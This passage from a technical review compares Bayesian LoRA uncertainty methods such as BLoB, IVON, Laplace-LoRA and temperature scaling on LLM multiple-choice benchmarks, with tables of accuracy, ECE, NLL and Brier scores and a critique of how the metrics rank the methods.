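Both ensembles have the same mean and the same number of samples, and they improve ECE and NLL by about the same amount. Only the one with BLoB's own noise loses accuracy. The difference is largest on WinoGrande-M, where accuracy is 83.9% for the posterior mean, 82.0% with BLoB's noise and 83.8% with the replacement noise.

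So ten samples can be enough to improve the probabilities without losing accuracy. Because both kinds of noise lower average confidence by roughly five points, the result also suggests that overall width isn't all that matters. The directions in which the weights vary may matter too. SWAG's results are consistent with this, since it bases its spread on how the weights moved during training and lost no accuracy on average. But none of these studies compared directions while holding everything else fixed.

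### How the replacement noise works

Training-Free Bayesianization starts from any trained adapter and needs no gradients. It first computes the singular value decomposition of the adapter matrix, B = U·diag(d)·Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and d lists how strongly B acts along each of them. Replacing B with B′ = U·diag(d) and A with A′ = VᵀA leaves the adapter's product BA unchanged.

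The method then adds Gaussian noise to A′, with a standard deviation of

σ / dᵢ

for every entry in row i. Multiplying by B′ scales that row by dᵢ, so the division cancels. The noise in the full weight matrix therefore has the same size, σ, in every direction that the adapter can change. One number controls the width of the whole posterior.

To choose σ, Shi and colleagues use 500 training questions, with the adapter's own answers as labels. They look for the largest σ that changes NLL on these questions by no more than 0.3% from its noise-free value, using five rounds of binary search between 0.001 and 0.015. They prove that, if the loss is convex near zero noise, choosing the largest acceptable σ is equivalent to minimising NLL plus a suitably weighted penalty for distance from a prior.

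The tolerance is relative, which is a problem for badly overfitted adapters. If an adapter's NLL on the training questions is only 0.01, a change of 0.3% is 0.00003, so the search may stop while the noise is still too small to correct the overconfidence. For an ordinary adapter on WinoGrande-S, the method lowered ECE only from 17.0 to 13.0. Shi and colleagues note that a larger tolerance is usually acceptable for overfitted adapters. On Llama 2 7B, they set it to 0.5% or 1% depending on how overfitted the adapter was, and ECE on WinoGrande-S fell from 29.8 to 16.3.

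They also tried replacing NLL with the share of answers that change, and allowed 1% of answers to change. With BLoB's posterior mean on Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered ECE on WinoGrande-S from 8.2 under the NLL rule to 3.0. But on WinoGrande-M it raised ECE from 3.8 to 7.4, probably because the extra noise made the model underconfident. The method removes the need to train a posterior, but the user still has to choose a tolerance, and no single choice was best on all six datasets.

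### Adjusting IVON's variance after training

With IVON, a user can move between the posterior mean and full sampling by multiplying the learned variances by a factor τ, where 0 gives the posterior mean and 1 gives full sampling. When Cong and colleagues (2024) raised τ from 0 to 1, NLL generally fell and the error rate generally rose, with a few minor exceptions. A user could therefore choose a small τ if accuracy matters most, or a larger one if good probabilities matter more.

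The 2025 paper also has a τ, but increasing it reduces the variance, whereas in the 2024 paper increasing τ raises it. In the 2025 paper, τ multiplies λ, which acts as the size of the training set. Variance is inversely proportional to λ, so a τ of 5 divides every variance by five, as a τ of 0.2 does in the 2024 paper. The posterior mean corresponds to an infinite τ in the 2025 paper.

Cong and colleagues tested four finite values on adapters trained on OpenBookQA, using college-level questions on five subjects from MMLU:

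| τ (2025) | Variance, as a share of the learned value | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41.8% | 12.0 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 42.3% | 13.4 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 42.9% | 12.1 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 42.8% | 11.9 | 1.28 |
| Infinite (posterior mean) | 0 | 42.4% | 13.1 | 1.29 |

They highlight the 1.1-point gain in accuracy at τ = 5, with almost no change in ECE or NLL. But the five subjects have only about 550 questions in total, so the gain is about six more correct answers. ECE also rises and falls with no clear pattern. It is safer to conclude that the variance made little difference on these questions.

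Even when τ is 1, the posterior in the 2025 study is much narrower than the standard Bayesian one, in which λ equals the number of training questions. Cong and colleagues set λ to 500,000 for the three smaller datasets and 1,000,000 for the others. WinoGrande-S has 640 questions, so its λ is about 780 times the standard value. For the same estimated curvature, this makes every standard deviation about 28 times smaller on WinoGrande-S and about ten times smaller on BoolQ, the largest dataset.

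A larger λ can make training more stable, and the 2024 paper recommends the smallest value that keeps it stable. The resulting ensemble is useful in practice, but its spread doesn't directly measure how much uncertainty the training data leave.

### Removing the most uncertain weights

Using an ensemble of samples from IVON's posterior instead of the posterior mean lowered accuracy by 1.1 points in the 2024 study and by 0.1 in the 2025 study. One difference is that the later study pruned the 10% of weights with the highest variance. These weights are hardly constrained by the training answers, so they should contribute little to the predictions but add a lot of noise to the samples.

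To test this idea on the question datasets, Cong and colleagues pruned between 0% and 50% of the weights, choosing them either by variance or at random. Pruning a small share by variance clearly improved calibration and hardly changed accuracy. Pruning by variance also gave higher accuracy and likelihood than random pruning at every level. This is good evidence that IVON's variances identify weights that the adapter can do without.

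The 2025 study is weaker evidence that pruning explains why sampling did less harm, because it also used a different model and larger batches, stored the pretrained weights at lower precision, and left the output layer without an adapter. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, pruning greatly improved the posterior mean as well as the samples. The mean has no sampling noise, so pruning must also help in some other way, for example by removing weights that have fitted quirks of the training set.

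The same caution applies to the comparison with BLoB, which lost 1.7 points of accuracy on Llama 3.2 3B. BLoB's adapters weren't pruned, and its matrix B has no variances to prune by. Sampling also lowered BLoB's average ECE by 5.5 points, compared with 3.2 for IVON, and left it at about half of IVON's value (5.4 against 10.1). Some of IVON's advantage in accuracy probably comes from staying closer to its mean.

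### How many samples are worth drawing

Each sample requires another run of the model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the 1,267 WinoGrande questions took 17 seconds with an ordinary adapter and 193 seconds with ten BLoB samples. The posterior mean takes no more computing time than an ordinary adapter.

On WinoGrande-S, Wang and colleagues drew between 1 and 160 samples and found that larger ensembles gave better uncertainty estimates. Shi and colleagues repeated this with their own noise. ECE and NLL generally improved with more samples, but the difference between ten samples and very large numbers was small. In theory, the Brier score should behave similarly, since ten independent samples achieve 90% of the reduction that infinitely many would.

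Noise in the last layer only is much cheaper, because the earlier layers then need to run only once per question. Shi and colleagues tested this with an ordinary adapter trained on all six datasets together, using the same σ as for the full model:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter without noise | 86.70% | 4.74 | 0.35 | 118 |
| 10 samples, noise in all layers | 86.45% | 1.05 | 0.34 | 1,114 |
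| 10 samples, noise in the last layer | 86.53% | 1.14 | 0.34 | 182 |
| 100 samples, noise in the last layer | 86.75% | 0.92 | 0.33 | 924 |

Shi and colleagues prefer 100 last-layer samples, which take less time than ten full ones and score slightly better. But even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of roughly 0.7 to 1.7 on the 7,173 test questions, so the three ensembles are too close to rank by ECE. Ten last-layer samples seem the best choice here, since they give nearly all of the improvement for about 1.5 times the original computing time. Adapters trained on single small datasets were much more overconfident than this one and may need noise in more layers.

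Sampling can also help when a model writes out its solution instead of choosing an option. On GSM8K, Cong and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 solutions from Qwen2.5 3B. Accuracy was 68.3% when all 32 came from IVON's posterior mean and 68.7% when four sampled models wrote eight each. The difference is about five problems out of 1,319, so it could easily be chance. They report that the sampled models' advantage became clearer with more solutions and more models, up to 512 solutions from 64 models.

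### Results on unfamiliar questions

All three teams also tested their OpenBookQA-trained adapters on other datasets. The ARC questions are a small change from OpenBookQA, since they are also school science, and the college-level MMLU questions are a larger one. The MMLU rows cover chemistry and physics for the first method and for the last, which is Training-Free Bayesianization applied to BLoB's posterior mean. They cover five subjects for the other two methods.

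| Method and model | Test questions | Accuracy, mean → samples | ECE, mean → samples | NLL, mean → samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB, Llama 2 7B | ARC | 73.4% → 72.0% | 12.4 → 7.5 | 0.78 → 0.72 |
| | MMLU | 36.8% → 38.2% | 19.0 → 14.0 | 1.49 → 1.42 |
| BLoB, Llama 3.2 3B | ARC | 76.4% → 74.9% | 12.9 → 7.1 | 0.80 → 0.68 |
| | MMLU | 41.2% → 39.6% | 16.2 → 12.0 | 1.33 → 1.29 |
| IVON, Llama 3.2 3B | ARC | 76.2% → 76.5% | 14.3 → 11.9 | 0.86 → 0.78 |
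| | MMLU | 42.4% → 41.8% | 13.1 → 12.0 | 1.29 → 1.27 |
| Training-free, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 85.3% → 85.3% | 8.8 → 5.2 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| | MMLU | 39.9% → 38.5% | 26.0 → 19.5 | 1.54 → 1.41 |

Sampling improves average ECE and NLL in every row, as it does on familiar questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling also improves accuracy under larger shifts. They base this on chemistry, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.8%. Each subject has only about 100 questions, so that gain is about three answers. In physics, accuracy fell slightly, from 31.9% to 31.6%.

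Later results don't support the claim. With BLoB on Llama 3.2 3B, sampling lowered accuracy in four of the five subjects, and it also lowered average MMLU accuracy for IVON and the training-free method.

The MMLU probabilities are still poor after sampling. Assigning equal probability to all four options gives an NLL of 1.386, and two of the four ensembles do worse. The other two do only slightly better, at 1.27 and 1.29, although they answer about 40% of the questions correctly.

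## Comparisons of calibration methods: do the metrics rank them alike?

ECE, NLL and the Brier score usually all improve when a method removes extreme overconfidence without changing many answers. But which of several such methods is best often depends on the metric, and sometimes a method is better than ordinary finetuning on one metric but not on another.

### Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling

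On WinoGrande-S, ECE and NLL largely agree. Yang and colleagues obtained these results with Llama 2 7B (ECE is in points throughout):

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 67.4% | 31.2 | 3.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67.8% | 29.4 | 2.81 |
| Average of the last three checkpoints | 67.4% | 29.7 | 2.58 |
| Average of three separately trained adapters | 68.0% | 24.7 | 2.46 |
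| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 67.4% | 22.8 | 0.98 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all layers | 67.3% | 2.1 | 0.60 |

Monte Carlo dropout sets a random 10% of the adapter's inputs to zero during both training and testing, and averages ten test-time predictions.

Full Laplace-LoRA has by far the best ECE and NLL, with almost no change in accuracy. Its ECE of 2.1 is about what a calibrated model would get on 1,267 questions. The last-layer version lowers NLL by 69% but ECE by only 27%. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is still about 90%, far above its accuracy. But its NLL per mistake fell from 9.7 to 3.0, so its mistakes are much less extreme.

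Temperature scaling comes into their second experiment, the one with 20% of each training set held out for validation. They used the held-out questions to fit the temperature and also to choose Laplace-LoRA's prior. Averages over the six datasets are:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 75.7% | 18.0 | 1.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 4.8 | 0.57 |

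Temperature scaling achieves 97% of Laplace-LoRA's improvement in NLL and 88% of its improvement in ECE. The two metrics rank the methods differently on ARC-Challenge, where temperature scaling has the better ECE (4.6 against 7.5) and Laplace-LoRA the better NLL (0.86 against 0.90). A calibrated model could get either ECE by chance on about 300 test questions, so the ECE difference is weak evidence for temperature scaling.

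Laplace-LoRA doesn't have to hold out any questions, though. In the first experiment it used the whole training set and had an average NLL of 0.60, the same as temperature scaling had in the second. In this comparison, both methods use the same number of labelled questions, although the checkpoints differ. Laplace-LoRA did better on WinoGrande-S (0.60 against 0.68), where 20% of the training set is only 128 questions, and temperature scaling did better on WinoGrande-M (0.58 against 0.63).

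### Three methods with three different winners

In their 2024 paper, Cong and colleagues compared IVON, SWAG and Laplace-LoRA on the same model and datasets, averaging IVON's and SWAG's predictions over ten samples. The last four columns leave out the two WinoGrande datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier | Accuracy, four datasets | ECE, four | NLL, four | Brier, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
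| IVON | 77.8% | 10.6 | 1.11 | 0.35 | 79.5% | 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| SWAG | 77.2% | 8.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 79.7% | 6.9 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 75.7% | 7.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 78.7% | 6.8 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Over all six datasets, IVON has the highest accuracy, Laplace-LoRA the best ECE, and SWAG the best NLL and Brier score. Cong and colleagues describe IVON as comparable to the other two on ECE, NLL and the Brier score. This description fits the Brier score, but IVON's average NLL is nearly twice SWAG's.

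IVON's poor average comes entirely from WinoGrande, where its NLL is 2.25 on WinoGrande-S and 2.16 on WinoGrande-M. On the other four datasets, it has the best ECE, NLL and Brier score, though SWAG is slightly more accurate than IVON. The two WinoGrande datasets share their evaluation questions, so an average over all six datasets counts the same 1,267 questions twice.

This matters most for NLL, since it has no maximum. If a model makes very confident mistakes on one or two datasets, those datasets can largely determine an average over six. A reader choosing between these methods would learn more from the results on the dataset most like their own task.

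### Why diagonal Laplace improves NLL but worsens ECE

Laplace-LoRA has a simpler variant that keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher information, which treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others. In their 2025 paper, Cong and colleagues applied both versions to Llama 3.2 3B. On ARC-Easy, they found:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 88.4% | 10.5 | 1.03 |
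| Laplace-LoRA | 87.9% | 15.1 | 0.45 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 80.5% | 34.5 | 0.85 |

Diagonal Laplace makes nearly 70% more mistakes than ordinary finetuning and more than triples ECE, but its NLL is better. This is probably because it replaces overconfidence with severe underconfidence, which raises NLL much less.

The published numbers are enough to check this. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so in an overconfident bin the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed that bin's error rate. Diagonal Laplace's error rate over the whole test set is 19.5%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 19.5 points to its ECE. At least 15 of its 34.5 points must come from underconfidence.

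If the model is underconfident at every level, its average confidence is 80.5 − 34.5 = 46%. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.46 and divided the rest evenly among the other three options would have an NLL of

0.805 × (−ln 0.46) + 0.195 × (−ln 0.18) = 0.63 + 0.33 = 0.96

The actual value of 0.85 is somewhat better, as expected if confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. About two-thirds of the 0.96 comes from right answers. For the ordinary adapter, nearly all of the 1.03 comes from wrong answers, at about 8.9 per mistake.

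Full Laplace-LoRA must also be partly underconfident on ARC-Easy, since its ECE of 15.1 exceeds its error rate of 12.1%. Compared with ordinary finetuning, it more than halves NLL and hardly changes accuracy, but its ECE is worse.

Ignoring correlations between weights can make the predictions vary far too much. Suppose an answer depends only on the sum of m weights, and the training data determine that sum with curvature k. With an inverse prior variance of c, the full Laplace approximation gives the sum a variance of m/(mk + c), while the diagonal version gives m/(k + c). For k = 99, c = 1 and m = 100, these are about 0.01 and 1. The diagonal variance is larger because it ignores the fact that an increase in one weight has to be offset by a decrease in others. Yang and colleagues also found that diagonal approximations did not consistently improve ECE and NLL.

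The drop in accuracy has a separate cause: averaging Gaussian logits is guaranteed to preserve the adapter's answers only when there are two options. Diagonal Laplace changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the two WinoGrande datasets and BoolQ, which have two options. On the datasets with four options, it lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 7.9 on ARC-Easy, but by only 0.2 on OpenBookQA.

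BoolQ is therefore a cleaner example of disagreement between NLL and ECE. Accuracy barely changed (86.6% before and 86.7% after), while NLL improved from 0.59 to 0.43 and ECE worsened from 10.2 to 17.1.

The ARC-Easy result holds for more than one model. In the 2024 paper, diagonal Laplace improved Llama 2 7B's NLL on the same dataset from 1.52 to 0.70, but accuracy fell by 3.1 points, ECE rose from 14.5 to 24.2 and the Brier score rose from 0.29 to 0.35. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues found the same pattern with full Laplace-LoRA. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ARC-Challenge, NLL improved from 1.00 to 0.72, but accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.5%, ECE rose from 10.0 to 31.9 and the Brier score rose from 0.21 to 0.36.

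Laplace-LoRA also made NLL worse for larger Qwen3 models, which had a better NLL to begin with. For the 14-billion-weight model, it raised NLL on ARC-Challenge from 0.54 to 0.85. An improvement in NLL over a very overconfident baseline is thus weak evidence of good calibration, because even a badly underconfident model can achieve it.

### Temperature scaling on newer models

Samplawski and colleagues tested whether complex Bayesian methods do better than temperature scaling on the usual datasets. The table averages their OpenBookQA results over five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights:

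| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 85.9% | 9.8 | 0.62 | 0.229 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.9% | 4.0 | 0.39 | 0.199 |
| BLoB | 86.1% | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.195 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 85.7% | 5.5 | 0.47 | 0.209 |

The metrics rank the methods alike here, but temperature scaling and BLoB are nearly tied on all of them. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that these tests can't distinguish a complex Bayesian method from a simple baseline. Finetuning adds little knowledge on such datasets, and a single temperature can correct much of the remaining error in confidence.

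BLoB has a clearer advantage over temperature scaling when the model is less accurate. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest Qwen3 model had an accuracy of 63.3% with BLoB and 60.1% with temperature scaling, and BLoB was also better on ECE (4.5 against 8.4), NLL (0.90 against 1.06) and the Brier score (0.48 against 0.54). Changing the temperature could not have produced this gain in accuracy. With the largest model, accuracy was almost equal, and temperature scaling had a better ECE and a better NLL (0.22 against 0.26).

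Results on MathVerse, the math problems with diagrams, are similar. The researchers also tested ScalaBL, which puts a Gaussian on a short vector s between the two adapter matrices:

W = W₀ + B·diag(s)·A

With a rank of 8, s has eight entries in each layer, so ScalaBL learns only eight means and eight variances per layer. On MathVerse, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 58.4% accuracy with ScalaBL and 51.1% with temperature scaling. ScalaBL also had a better NLL (1.07 against 1.14) and Brier score (0.56 against 0.62), but a worse ECE (15.3 against 9.7). Someone choosing by ECE alone would pick temperature scaling, which gets about 23 more of the 315 test questions wrong.

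### How rankings change with training-set size

With very little training data, the choice of metric can almost reverse the ranking. With more data, the methods become hard to tell apart. The table gives results for the Qwen3 model with eight billion weights on WinoGrande, first with 160 training questions and then with 10,234:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 71.7% → 85.9% | 26.4 → 5.3 | 3.03 → 0.36 | 0.54 → 0.21 |
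| Ensemble of ten adapters | 71.3% → 85.2% | 25.2 → 5.2 | 2.54 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 71.5% → 85.7% | 23.1 → 4.1 | 2.06 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.22 |
| Temperature scaling | 71.7% → 85.9% | 13.2 → 5.8 | 0.64 → 0.37 | 0.41 → 0.22 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 71.2% → 85.9% | 17.7 → 2.3 | 0.65 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| BLoB | 73.9% → 85.0% | 12.6 → 3.5 | 0.72 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.22 |
| ScalaBL | 73.4% → 82.5% | 15.2 → 2.3 | 0.80 → 0.39 | 0.41 → 0.25 |

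With 160 questions, BLoB has the best accuracy, ECE and Brier score, but its NLL is slightly worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The best four methods by NLL are temperature scaling, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and ScalaBL, in that order, but Laplace-LoRA has the worst Brier score and ECE of the four. BLoB probably makes some very confident mistakes, which count heavily in NLL, while Laplace-LoRA avoids them by being unsure about almost everything.

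With 10,234 training questions, ordinary finetuning is about as good as most of the Bayesian methods on NLL and the Brier score. ScalaBL ties for the best ECE but has the worst accuracy, NLL and Brier score. Judged by ECE alone, it would look like one of the two best methods, even though it gets about 43 more of the 1,267 evaluation questions wrong than ordinary finetuning does.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adaptation is most useful for small training sets. But their comparison strongly favours temperature scaling on these sets, because they fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled questions, nearly 190 times as many as the smallest training set contains. Someone with that many labels would do better to train on most of them, since ordinary finetuning on 10,234 questions gives a much lower NLL (0.36) than finetuning on 160 and then scaling (0.64). Yang and colleagues'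 second experiment is fairer to Bayesian methods.

Small training sets can also make a Bayesian method fail in a way that ECE and NLL don't reveal. The smallest Qwen3 model, trained on WinoGrande-S with BLoB, had an accuracy of 50.1%, an ECE of 1.6, an NLL of 0.694 and a Brier score of 0.501. A model that gave both options a probability of 0.5 would have almost exactly the same scores. The penalty in BLoB's loss probably outweighed the weak evidence in the training questions, so the adapter learned nothing useful.

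Laplace-LoRA answered 57.4% of the same questions correctly, with an ECE of 6.3, an NLL of 0.708 and the same Brier score as BLoB. BLoB therefore ranks above it on ECE and NLL despite having learned nothing. The two methods differ only slightly in NLL but by more than seven percentage points in accuracy.

### Rankings on unfamiliar questions

One argument for Bayesian methods is that a temperature fitted on familiar questions may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, write that methods such as temperature scaling often become less effective when the data change. A posterior could in principle do better, because the predictions from its samples may differ more on questions unlike those in the training set.

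Yang and colleagues (2023) trained adapters on OpenBookQA and tested them on MMLU exam questions in four areas. Laplace-LoRA clearly helped on these unfamiliar questions, improving both ECE and NLL in every area. In computer science, it lowered ECE from 34.2 to 15.8 and NLL from 1.90 to 1.35. In engineering, law and health, NLL stayed between 1.50 and 1.74, worse than the 1.39 from giving all four answers equal probability.

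Temperature scaling wasn't part of that comparison, but Samplawski and colleagues included it in a similar one. They used a corrected version of MMLU and the Qwen3 model with eight billion weights, again trained on OpenBookQA. Averages over biology, computer science, chemistry, math and physics are:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 67.6% | 21.8 | 1.24 | 0.504 |
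| Ensemble of ten adapters | 68.2% | 19.2 | 1.08 | 0.474 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 67.7% | 16.8 | 0.99 | 0.461 |
| BLoB | 68.3% | 14.9 | 0.89 | 0.436 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 66.9% | 11.4 | 0.81 | 0.433 |
| ScalaBL | 68.6% | 14.1 | 0.80 | 0.412 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.6% | 12.6 | 0.77 | 0.415 |

Laplace-LoRA has the best ECE, temperature scaling the best NLL, and ScalaBL the best accuracy and Brier score. The subjects have only about 500 questions in total, so the differences among these three are small compared with the uncertainty. But temperature scaling clearly still works on these questions. It also has the best average NLL for the models with 4 and 14 billion weights.

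It works less well when the model is already calibrated on familiar questions. In Circuit Logic, the same problem can appear as a drawing of a circuit or as a written formula. Samplawski and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model on formulas and tested it on both:

| Method | Accuracy, formulas | ECE, formulas | Accuracy, circuits | ECE, circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 84.8% | 3.1 | 62.5% | 12.6 |
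| Temperature scaling | 84.8% | 3.0 | 62.5% | 12.3 |
| BLoB | 83.1% | 2.8 | 63.2% | 7.9 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 82.6% | 6.9 | 60.2% | 3.3 |

The ordinary adapter was already close to calibrated on formulas, so the fitted temperature was probably close to 1 and had little effect on circuits. BLoB was equally well calibrated on formulas and did better on circuits, as supporters of Bayesian methods would expect. However, this result comes from one model and one task, and BLoB's ECE on circuits varied by 2.8 points between runs.

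Training-Free Bayesianization has the lowest ECE on circuits but the highest on formulas. Perhaps it is less confident than the other methods on both, which would hurt calibration where accuracy is high and help where it is low. Diagonal Laplace is a clearer example. In the 2025 paper by Cong and colleagues, it had the highest ECE of all methods on OpenBookQA (17.1) and the lowest on the college-level MMLU questions (8.4).

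Diagonal Laplace's ECE also fell as the questions became harder. With the OpenBookQA adapters, it was 17.1 on OpenBookQA (81.4% accuracy), 14.0 on ARC-Easy (79.0%) and 9.4 on ARC-Challenge (70.4%). If the model is underconfident on all three datasets, its average confidence is about 64%, 65% and 61%, which changes too little to be evidence that it recognises difficult questions. A low ECE under a distribution shift is therefore convincing only if the method is also calibrated on familiar data.

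Samplawski and colleagues added increasing noise to the medical scans in SLAKE and measured the entropy of the model's probabilities on the questions it got wrong. At the highest noise level, BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy than ordinary finetuning, meaning they were less confident in their wrong answers. Temperature scaling was again competitive even though it applies the same temperature to clean and noisy images, so high entropy on mistakes can come from lower confidence in general. A better test of whether a method responds to noise would compare how much its confidence falls between a clean image and a noisy copy.

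### Choosing which questions to label

In active learning, a model's uncertainty decides which training questions to label next, so it affects more than the final probabilities. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on SymbolicRegressionQA, the task of matching a plotted curve to its formula, with the following procedure:

1. Label ten random questions.
2. Train a new adapter on the labelled questions for 1,000 steps.
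3. Draw 1,000 unlabelled questions at random and score the model's uncertainty about each.
4. Label the ten with the highest scores, add them to the training set and return to step 2.

Methods that make a single prediction used the entropy of that prediction as the score. The Bayesian methods used BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the samples' predictions.

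Suppose two posterior samples give "true" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693, and each sample has an entropy of 0.325, so BALD is the difference, 0.368. If both samples give 0.5, the average has the same entropy, but BALD is zero. BALD therefore favors questions on which the samples confidently disagree, since a label would show that some of them are wrong. It gives a low score to questions on which every sample's probability is near 0.5.

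All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the single-prediction methods. ScalaBL did especially well, and the ensemble and Training-Free Bayesianization were also strong. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA did poorly because the curvature estimate is bad with so few questions.

This ranking differs greatly from the one on the same dataset with all 10,000 training questions. There, ScalaBL had the worst NLL (0.141) and the ensemble the second worst (0.132), while temperature scaling (0.090) and ordinary finetuning (0.092) were among the best. The researchers suggest that ScalaBL's small number of uncertain directions acts as useful regularisation when data are scarce. The same restriction may prevent it from fitting a large dataset as closely.

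Samplawski and colleagues consider active learning a stronger case for Bayesian methods than the usual calibration tests. However, each method trained on the questions it had selected, so it could have a better NLL because it selected better questions or just because it was less overconfident after training on very few. Training every method on each of the selected sets would separate the two effects.

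### What the methods cost

With ten samples, BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization are much slower than a single prediction, and Samplawski and colleagues found no large differences in speed among them. The three methods use about as much peak memory as a single adapter because the samples run one after another. An ensemble of ten adapters also needs ten training runs and ten times the adapter storage.

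Laplace-LoRA doesn't run the whole network repeatedly, but Samplawski and colleagues found that it was still slower than a single prediction and needed far more memory, especially with large models. Yang and colleagues reported only about 1–5% more memory, but they measured finetuning and the estimation of curvature, whereas Samplawski and colleagues measured prediction. To make a prediction, Laplace-LoRA needs the rate at which each answer logit changes with each adapter weight, which probably accounts for the extra memory.

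Temperature scaling adds almost no time or memory to a prediction, so its main requirement is labelled data. Samplawski and colleagues advise that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and fit a temperature. This is sensible when more labels are easy to get. When they are scarce, as with rare medical cases, it may be better to train on all the labelled data and use a Bayesian method.

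### A newer method and the problem of fair baselines

*Bayesian-LoRA* describes another way to get a posterior without learning a separate variance for every adapter weight. For each of the two adapter matrices, Lin and colleagues introduce a much smaller random matrix U, and two learned matrices expand it to full size:

mean of A given U = T₁UT₂

They add Gaussian noise around this mean and treat B in the same way, with its own small matrix. U starts as a Gaussian sample, and an invertible neural network (a normalizing flow) transforms it so that its distribution can take more complicated shapes than a Gaussian. If U is fixed and the noise shrinks to zero, the result is an ordinary adapter. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train.

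Lin and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion weights and report reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL, with competitive accuracy. Such percentages depend heavily on the baseline. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on WinoGrande-S, Laplace-LoRA reduced ECE by 93% and NLL by 81%, mainly because ordinary finetuning had done so badly there. The two papers also put adapters on different parts of the model, so we can't use their percentages to rank the methods.

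Lin and colleagues also train with label smoothing, which can reduce overconfidence without a posterior. It replaces the target of 1 for the correct answer with a slightly lower number and spreads the rest over the alternatives. With their smoothing factor of 0.1 and two answer options, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, so the training loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.95 and rises if the logits move further apart.

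The effect is much weaker if the smoothing covers the full vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so the target probability for the wrong answer is about 0.000003. After renormalisation over the two answers, the optimal confidence would be above 0.99999. A comparison with ordinary finetuning therefore isolates the benefit of the posterior only if both methods use the same label smoothing over the same set of tokens.

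## Released models before and after instruction tuning

The experiments so far finetuned a model on one dataset and mostly tested it on similar questions. Companies that release chat models train them more broadly. They train a pretrained model, or base model, on example conversations and usually also on judgments of which answers are better. Many developers release both the base model and the model after this instruction tuning, so anyone can compare their probabilities.

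OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made an early comparison of a model's calibration before and after instruction tuning, using GPT-4's probabilities for options A to D on part of MMLU. The model's confidence generally matched its accuracy before tuning, but its calibration was significantly worse afterwards. Accuracy hardly changed on a separate set of multiple-choice exam questions, where the average score was 73.7% before tuning and 74.0% after.

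### Six pairs of models on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models and their instruction-tuned versions on four-option MMLU questions. They took confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters and computed ECE with ten bins. Both versions got the same plain prompt. The tuned version then answered again with its chat template, the format that marks text as coming from the user or the assistant.

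Each cell below gives the base model, the tuned model and the tuned model with its template. ECE is in points.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 → 11.8 → 16.7 | 0.171 → 0.189 → 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% → 79.3% | 5.7 → 8.0 → 10.9 | 0.123 → 0.141 → 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% → 73.0% | 4.3 → 24.0 → 24.2 | 0.171 → 0.239 → 0.246 |
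| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% → 83.2% | 4.0 → 11.3 → 13.7 | 0.114 → 0.128 → 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% → 58.1% | 6.2 → 38.4 → 42.1 | 0.197 → 0.381 → 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% → 74.5% | 10.3 → 22.3 → 24.5 | 0.142 → 0.226 → 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% → 71.8% → 72.9% | 6.2 → 19.3 → 22.0 | 0.153 → 0.217 → 0.232 |

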